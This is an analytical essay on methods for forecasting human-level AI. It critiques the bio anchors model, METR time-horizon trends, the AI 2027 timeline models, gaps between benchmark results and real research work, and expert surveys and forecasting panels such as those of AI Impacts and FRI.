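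Over ten years, her rate cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of 16. The study's own rate cuts it by a factor of about 180, and threefold progress each year cuts it by a factor of 59,000. Her caution therefore accounts for about a tenfold difference over the decade, and her choice of evidence for a further difference of about 300-fold. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was an easy one.

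The retrospective post concludes that Cotra's method was sound and that correcting the growth figures would have given a date near 2030. Crox's own account supports the method less strongly, because Epoch's growth figures alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from cutting the computation required for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

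Crox based that cut on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he extrapolated from there to 100%. He calls this the more debatable of his two changes. It also makes his date of about 2030 depend much more on a judgement of what current AI can do than on the brain.

The rate of algorithmic progress is also unsettled. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, which agree that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every six to eight months. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the computation needed to match a level of ability others had already reached fell 16- to 60-fold each year. This rate is a different quantity, because catching up is easier than leading and because it includes improvements made after the main training.

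Cotra's model used single numbers for several of these uncertain rates. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected in 2022 that this made the model overconfident. If she had given algorithmic progress a wide range, the model would have assigned a higher probability to arrival by 2031 than the 10% it did.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that better inputs would not improve the forecast. He thought brains and machines use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain uses does not help predict when AGI will arrive. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the old calculations irrelevant.

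The lowest anchor gives him some support. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what a brain does in thirty years by the estimate above, but GPT-3 was nowhere near a third of the way to replacing a thirty-year-old at work.

Brains and machines may also differ in how they best balance size against data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little data. A commenter on Cotra's post pointed out that an animal can't easily make the same correction, since it would have to live twice as long to double its data. Evolution may therefore have favoured larger brains than an engineer would need. Another commenter replied that a large network also learns more from each example, and that this may matter most for general intelligence.

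Yudkowsky's comparison with electrical power is less convincing. Since 2020, AI has improved fairly predictably as developers used more computation, but it has no such relationship with watts. No new method has replaced the one that Cotra assumed. This is evidence that computation is a useful measure of progress, but a forecaster can accept that without using the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI needs. Crox's revision does almost exactly this.

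Holden Karnofsky defended the model as a way to bound the date, not pinpoint it. A rough bound is better than none for people who have to make decisions anyway, and Open Philanthropy was deciding how to spend its money. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* similarly argues for treating such forecasts as small updates that turn "near-total uncertainty into merely partial uncertainty". It also reports that the model's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result, though it acknowledges that this could be good judgement or good luck.

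Yudkowsky is right that the brain's computation does not determine a date. Karnofsky still has a point, because he needs only the weaker claim that knowing roughly how much computation a brain does makes some dates much less plausible.

### Checking an early date

Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985 is a good test of that weaker claim. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec's account of his own forecasts, reports that AI researchers' computers ran at about a million instructions a second from the 1950s until the late 1980s. Even if their speed had doubled every two years from 1965, it would have reached only a billion by 1985. That is one ten-thousandth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range, which doesn't include the computing needed for training.

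Simon could have answered that a well-designed program would need far less computation than a brain. Carlsmith's bridge comparison allows for this, though one of his advisers, Paul Christiano, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks. Simon would therefore have needed a specific reason to think that programs could be so much more efficient than the brain. When Moravec estimated in the 1970s that matching the brain would take a trillion operations a second, people thought him "horribly pessimistic", but he later raised the figure a hundredfold.

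The same check gives little reason to doubt Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI by 2028 or 2029. Crox puts the best systems of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. If that figure kept growing 12-fold a year, it would pass his revised requirement of 2 × 10³² around the end of 2029, and the original 10³⁶ in 2033. Neither date is absurdly early, and the brain estimates are far too rough for us to choose between them.

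## Testing a date drawn from a trend line

A forecaster who extends a measured trend doesn't need to know anything about the brain. They plot past results, fit a line through them and find the date on which the line crosses some chosen level. Anyone can do this with any series that has been rising, so the reader has to ask what lies behind the line:

- What does the chart measure?
- Does that quantity stand for the event in the forecast?
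- What level counts as arrival, and who chose it?
- Which curve did the forecaster fit, and would another fit as well?
- Would the same method have worked on earlier data?

Moravec's forecast of cheap hardware was roughly right, but computing speed was a poor stand-in for HLMI. Many forecasters now extend a different trend, the length of the tasks AI can complete, and the research non-profit METR publishes the best-known chart of it.

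### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people. It gives tasks to skilled testers, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's results, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. If *t* is the time people need, *h* the system's 50% horizon and *p* its chance of success, the curve is:

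*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)ᵇ

The exponent *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, which makes *b* about 0.58. The model would therefore still succeed about 40% of the time on a task of nearly ten hours, twice its 50% horizon, and about 31% of the time at four times the horizon. A system with a five-hour horizon will fail at some shorter tasks and succeed at some longer ones.

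According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are those of a new employee or contractor who doesn't know the project. Someone who already knows the code may be much quicker. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. HLMI has to do every task, including those on which AI is furthest behind, so a horizon for software can't be used as the horizon for HLMI.

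In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Computers score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these limitations. Witkin also objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers to estimate how long the tasks take humans.

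Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for such errors. A systematic error as large as the spread between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart suggests. Testing Witkin's complaint that the tasks are unrealistic requires results from real work rather than another reanalysis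 of the same tasks.

### How fast the trend has been

Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. Growth seemed faster from 2024 on, with horizons perhaps doubling every three to five months, but only six models supported that estimate. A forecaster in early 2025 therefore had to choose between two trend lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. From there, a seven-month doubling time would give about 3.3 hours a year later, and a four-month one would give 8. Both projections were too low, though the faster one was closer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 12 hours, according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

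METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The whole interval is above the slower trend line's 3.3 hours, but it leaves the growth rate very uncertain. OpenAI's o1 had reached 40 minutes in December 2024. Growth from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months means doubling every 3.4 months, while growth to 5 hours would mean doubling every 4.8 months, and growth to 66 hours every 2.1 months. The interval was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of where its ability ended. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within weeks this was hardly enough.

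Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that each doubling of task length is about equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 managed 4 minutes in March 2023, so the best models got through this easy range in the 21 months before o1. They have improved faster since then, even though each doubling is now harder, so the easy range can't explain the recent speed-up.

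Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. No scale measures AI ability in equal steps, as a thermometer measures temperature, so whether AI is "improving exponentially" depends on the measure used. This is a good objection to treating METR's chart as a graph of intelligence. It is a weaker objection to a forecast that a horizon will pass 100 hours by some date, because that forecast only requires the trend to be regular.

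### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means horizons grow tenfold in a year. They added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite.

Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that AGI is a milestone, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

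The difference plausibly comes from how models are trained. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a computer can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

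AI research needs both kinds of work, which limits what a forecaster can infer from progress in the faster-improving kind. Suppose half the time on a research project goes into judgement and waiting for results. If AI did the other half instantly, the project would still take half as long as before.

### From 16 hours to a working year

By spring 2026 the best model had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, the length above which METR considered measurements on its earlier suite unreliable. The time needed to get from there to a longer horizon is:

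months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 16 hours)

| Target | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |

Counted from spring 2026, the dates run from spring 2027 to spring 2030. All four start from the same measurement and assume exponential growth. Other choices and errors move the date too:

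| Change | Size | Effect at 3.6 months | Effect at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50%, going by Opus 4.5 | 10.7-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| Top of the interval for Opus 4.6 instead of the bottom | 13-fold | 13 months | 26 months |
| Systematic error in the human times, by ErnestScribbler's estimate | 2.3-fold | 4 months | 8 months |

METR can narrow the interval by adding long tasks, but testing cannot show whether the target should be a month or a year, so the forecaster has to argue for that choice separately. An employer might happily use a system that completes half of its month-long projects if the work is easy to check, or might find a system that fails one time in five useless because nobody can tell which results are wrong.

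### The timeline model behind *AI 2027*

One of the models behind *AI 2027* extended METR's trend to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI that does the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. Its main inputs were the 80% horizon in early 2025 (about 15 minutes), how long the next doubling would take, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and the shape of the curve. The model gave considerable weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

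In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique, and the shape of this curve was a main target. It reaches infinity on a finite date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, for example, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.6, and all the infinitely many doublings together take 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The starting horizon appears nowhere in that sum, and titotal also complained that the model's dates depended very little on the data. The effect is easy to see if the target is a working year and the starting point changes from 15 minutes to 15 seconds:

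| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
| 15 seconds | 85 months | 39 months |

Making the AI sixty times worse delays the date by more than two years on the ordinary exponential, but by only about five months on the other curve.

Replying for the authors, Lifland conceded and corrected some errors but defended superexponential growth. He argued that an AI that can do any project a person can, however long, has no finite horizon, so a curve that reaches infinity is not absurd in itself. That is a fair defence of the curve's shape, but it doesn't establish the date. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 15% after 30 months. A few years of noisy data can't settle which rate is right. The fall in doubling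 time from seven months to 3.6 fits a superexponential curve, but a burst of spending on reinforcement learning could also have caused it. In that case, growth would slow again once developers could no longer raise that spending so fast.

The group released a new model around the start of 2026. Its milestone is the "Automated Coder", reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and that Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

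Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, cutting the target to a third brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total change in his forecast. His impression may have been sound, but a reader who sees the new date on a chart could easily suppose that the trend had produced the whole change.

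By August the group was looking for other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that disagreements about superexponential growth can lead to vastly different predictions. They thus conceded much of what titotal had argued about the curve.

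Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

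The target here is less uncertain than with horizons, but the starting value is not well known. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and a starting uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027.

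The group also tried extending the trend in AI companies' revenue, and was surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method. They shared a model, but their medians in August still differed: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's middle 80% ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

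### How close reality has come to *AI 2027*

Outsiders began to check the scenario within months. In August 2025, the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's results for GPT-5, whose 80% horizon was 25 minutes. One reader noted that the superexponential line on the chart showed 4 hours at the end of that year, and called the result strong evidence against the *AI 2027* model. Another noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 75%, but the scenario required 85% by the end of the month.

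Those readers were right about 2025, since Opus 4.5 managed only 27 minutes that autumn. But Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in early 2026, a few months after the date on the chart. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who had dismissed the forecast at New Year would have had to reconsider by summer. The curve soon rose above actual results again, and by November 2026 it had reached tasks that take people months.

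In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in their scenario, *AI 2027*. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%. The scenario had a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive around March 2028, and at 70–90%, between about May 2027 and the start of 2028.

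Such a figure is useful because it applies to a forecast that the authors could no longer edit. But the authors are grading themselves, and one percentage combines many different predictions. Projecting a new date from it also assumes that progress will stay the same fraction behind. The scenario speeds up sharply once AI takes over more of the research, and that speedup may not follow the delayed schedule or happen at all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November, after METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic, Kokotajlo returned to expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027.

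### Nine minutes at Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the trend with what AI does inside the companies that build it. At 80% success, AI handles research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the tools the AI used.

METR has not measured every recent model, so Naam compares these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models that METR did measure, a gain of five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The resulting estimates are nearly 9 hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about 6 hours, which is 41 times Google's. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks more than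 a hundredfold.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. It seems odd that a system could do nearly half of three-hour tasks unaided and yet have a horizon of 16 minutes.

Both can be true because they refer to different points on one curve. Fitting METR's type of curve to October's success rates of 46% at about 2.8 hours and 35% at about 5.7 hours (the middle of each range) gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure matches Naam's, though partly by luck, since he adjusted for errors and this calculation doesn't. In real research, as on the benchmark, reliability falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a system can be useful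 on long tasks while failing too many short ones to work unsupervised.

The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing software to run finished models for users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Between August and October, they completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure. They often needed close supervision because work that looked finished could contain serious mistakes.

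Some of the 33-fold gap comes from whose time each side counts. METR's task lengths are for people new to the project, and METR estimated that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's lengths are for its own researchers, this difference could account for a factor of ten, leaving a factor of about three. Naam responds to the tenfold estimate by saying that the gaps are much larger than that. He is right that it doesn't explain everything, but the remaining gap at OpenAI would be less than two doublings.

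### A constant gap and a growing one

If real tasks always lag the benchmark by a factor of 33, the date moves later by five doublings. That is about 18 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and 35 months if it is seven.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. A lag of this kind changes the slope of the line, so there is no fixed number of months to add. Suppose the goal is a real research task of a working month at 80% success, starting from 16 minutes in October 2026. That requires 9.3 doublings:

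| Doubling time on real tasks | Date reached |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2029 |
| 7 months | March 2032 |
| 19 months | Mid-2041 |

The 19-month figure in the last row comes from fitting the same curve to OpenAI's figures for March. On that fit, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes by October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from under 13 minutes to 16. This supports Naam's claim that reliable performance has improved slowly. It also suggests why the two sides see different trends, since agents improved most on the long tasks they used to fail nearly every time.

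But the result is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the March figure for the longest tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of under 6 minutes in March and a doubling time of about four and a half months, close to METR's. Naam could use OpenAI's data on shorter tasks, so his estimate should be better than this one. Even so, he is inferring a trend from a few months at one company.

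The tasks may have changed as well. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in September, said that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If people assign harder three-hour tasks once the easier ones have become routine, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than real work. A company could use tasks that are both real and fixed by testing each new model on the same sample of its own past research tasks.

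The AI Futures Project can partly answer Naam, because its August forecast no longer depended on time horizons alone. But if agents fail at research as often as he says, the engineers who reported a fourfold speed-up may have overestimated it, and a forecast based on that speed-up would start from too high a number.

More months of data will help settle whether the gap is growing. By April 2027, OpenAI's 80% horizon will be about 50 minutes if it doubles every 3.6 months from October, or about 20 minutes if it doubles every 19 months.

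## Weighing expert surveys and forecasting panels

A forecaster can ask many informed people when they expect human-level machine intelligence and combine their answers, instead of extrapolating a trend. The result depends less on one person's judgement. But many of these people have already seen the trend extrapolations, so a survey that agrees with an extrapolation does little to confirm it.

### Who answers AI Impacts

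AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, such as NeurIPS. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The group's 2023 survey had more respondents (2,778), although AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time.

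The 2023 survey reported in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but would predict about 10% for mailing lists of more than 20,000 people, such as this survey's. AI Impacts paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. One reader of the paper was still sceptical, because researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently.

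Most of the known biases in the sample suggest that the survey's date is somewhat late. In 2023, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier than others. The 2024 survey probably also has too few staff from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues, and such staff may expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. However, these comparisons can't show how the 90% who didn't reply would have answered.

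### From answers to a date

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collects three points on a probability curve from each respondent, using one of two question versions assigned at random. In one, respondents are given probabilities, such as 50%, and name the year by which they think HLMI is that likely to arrive. In the other, they are given years and estimate the probability that HLMI will arrive by each. The second version tends to produce later dates.

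Turning these points into one date takes two steps, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains. The analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, then combines the curves. AI Impacts takes their average. Here are three invented respondents:

| Respondent | Chance of HLMI by 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 90% |
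| B | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| C | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| **Average** | **30%** | **44%** | **53%** |

B, the middle respondent, has a median year of 2050, but the average probability doesn't pass 50% until about 2057 because C is so doubtful. The survey's "median" is therefore not the middle researcher's date. An analyst could defend either averaging, which reflects how strongly C doubts that HLMI is coming, or using the middle respondent's date, which ignores that doubt.

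The fitted curves also matter more for distant dates. If someone answers only about the next fifty years and gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving in that time, the year in which their curve reaches 50% comes from the formula used to fit it.

### How the date has moved

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
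| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved twelve years closer in the next survey, a little over a year later. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the last two of these surveys, but AI Impacts had also expanded its invitations from researchers published at two venues to those published at six. The added venues can't explain the next change, because the 2024 survey used the same six and the date still moved five years closer. Over the four surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, so respondents have not kept placing HLMI the same number of years away.

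The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and the respondents had seen none of the progress of 2025 and 2026. The news site Cybernews polled only 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of them thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than doing every task. The poll therefore can't show how far researchers' HLMI dates have moved since 2024.

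### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task, and others when they will be able to do every occupation. Both questions are about when this will be possible, not when employers will adopt the machines.

An occupation is either a set of tasks or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the 2024 survey it was 56 years later. AI Impacts randomly assigns the two questions to different respondents, so the two groups should have had much the same beliefs, and the gap could arise without anyone contradicting themselves.

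The questions about tasks and occupations differ in more than that one word. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that only the task question tells people to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, while the occupation question first asks about particular jobs. Someone who has just thought about what a surgeon does may find full automation harder to imagine than someone who reads the phrase "every task". Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap between the answers is so large. Sarma and colleagues describe the task question as asking when AI can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a much lower bar than the survey's and makes the gap look less strange than it is.

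Neither 2042 nor 2098 can therefore stand for what AI researchers believe. Nor can their midpoint, 2070, because nothing suggests that the errors in the two answers cancel out. Two other results are more trustworthy. First, the dates moved closer to the present in both of the last two surveys under either wording, and AI Impacts had kept the questions almost identical. Second, the wording matters less for early arrival. In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037, a gap of ten years, while the 50% dates were 69 years apart. The 10% dates are therefore more useful than the medians to someone deciding whether to prepare for HLMI in the next decade or so.

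### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Superforecasters have been accurate on questions that resolve within months or a few years, so comparing them with experts helps separate skill at forecasting from knowledge of AI.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) checked near-term forecasts from a tournament it had held in 2022. Four concerned AI: scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%. Experts had given the Olympiad gold a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025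 with 35 points out of 42, as AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records.

The superforecasters clearly did worse on these four questions, but all four depended on how quickly language models learned to reason and recall facts, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Across all the questions that had resolved, which covered many other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. FRI found no clear relation between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

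FRI now runs a standing panel with monthly surveys, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The median alone doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, since a quarter gave 81% or more and a quarter gave 30% or less. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's questions, while the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories.

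FRI asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. FRI's report first presented this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen, but FRI corrected the text after commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, including titotal, objected. The two figures can differ a lot, because someone certain that progress will be moderate might still answer 23% if they expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid.

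In spring 2026, FRI asked when AI would first reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results:

| Group | 80% horizon expected by the end of 2026 | Median year for an eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

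The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which had already reached roughly the level the three groups expected for the end of the year.

The experts' two answers also imply very different growth rates. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only a little more than one doubling, yet the median expert expected it to take at least three years. The experts may have had a reason to expect such a sharp slowdown, but many of them may have answered the two questions without comparing the growth rates.

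### Todd's comparison

Todd joined FRI's panel in August 2025, so several of the forecasts he scored in October 2026 were his own. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Mostly below his | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
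| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Well below his on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Mostly about 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | Not given for these two alone | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI Impacts' 2024 survey) | 7% chance by the end of 2027 | Apparently September 2026 |

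The last outcome is OpenAI's claimed solution to a Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians may need several years to check it. Todd points out that AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, so the 2054 forecast looks far too late even if this proof fails.

Todd reports that AI experts forecast more accurately than superforecasters and the public but still underestimated how fast AI would progress. He gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

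An international panel of experts reached a similar view of the longer period, saying that few people predicted in 2021 where AI would be today. Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026) describes the panel's review, which appears every five years.

### How much the comparison proves

The five rows of the table amount to perhaps two or three independent tests. Models improved at FrontierMath, competitive programming, long software tasks and open mathematical problems largely because developers trained them on problems whose answers a computer can check. A forecaster who underestimated that method would have predicted too little progress on all four. Revenue is a partly separate test because it also depends on what customers will pay.

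Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he writes a newsletter about AGI, which gives him a stake in the result. His admission that he was too slow supports his larger argument that progress is fast. Of his five formal forecasts, he counts two as misses and three as within his intervals. If those were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss two or more about a quarter of the time. The direction and size of his misses are better evidence than their number, since scores on LiveCodeBench Pro reached more than twice his forecast a year early.

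His ranking of the groups is less secure. It fits FRI's 2022 tournament, but in spring 2026 the superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts did, and their median year for AGI was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. Perhaps the superforecasters learned from their errors faster than the experts did. If so, a reader who moves the superforecasters' current dates earlier because their 2022 forecasts were too slow may be correcting for a bias that the superforecasters have already reduced.

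Todd's claim that company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too early depends on his generous reading of their "six months" as six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger marks three of their forecasts for 2025 as missed: Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. The site doesn't name its authors and selects the "loudest" predictions, so its count is weak evidence about company leaders in general. If Todd's rule of one to three times the stated period holds for longer forecasts, Hassabis's "two to three years" from October 2026 means any time from late 2028 to late 2035.

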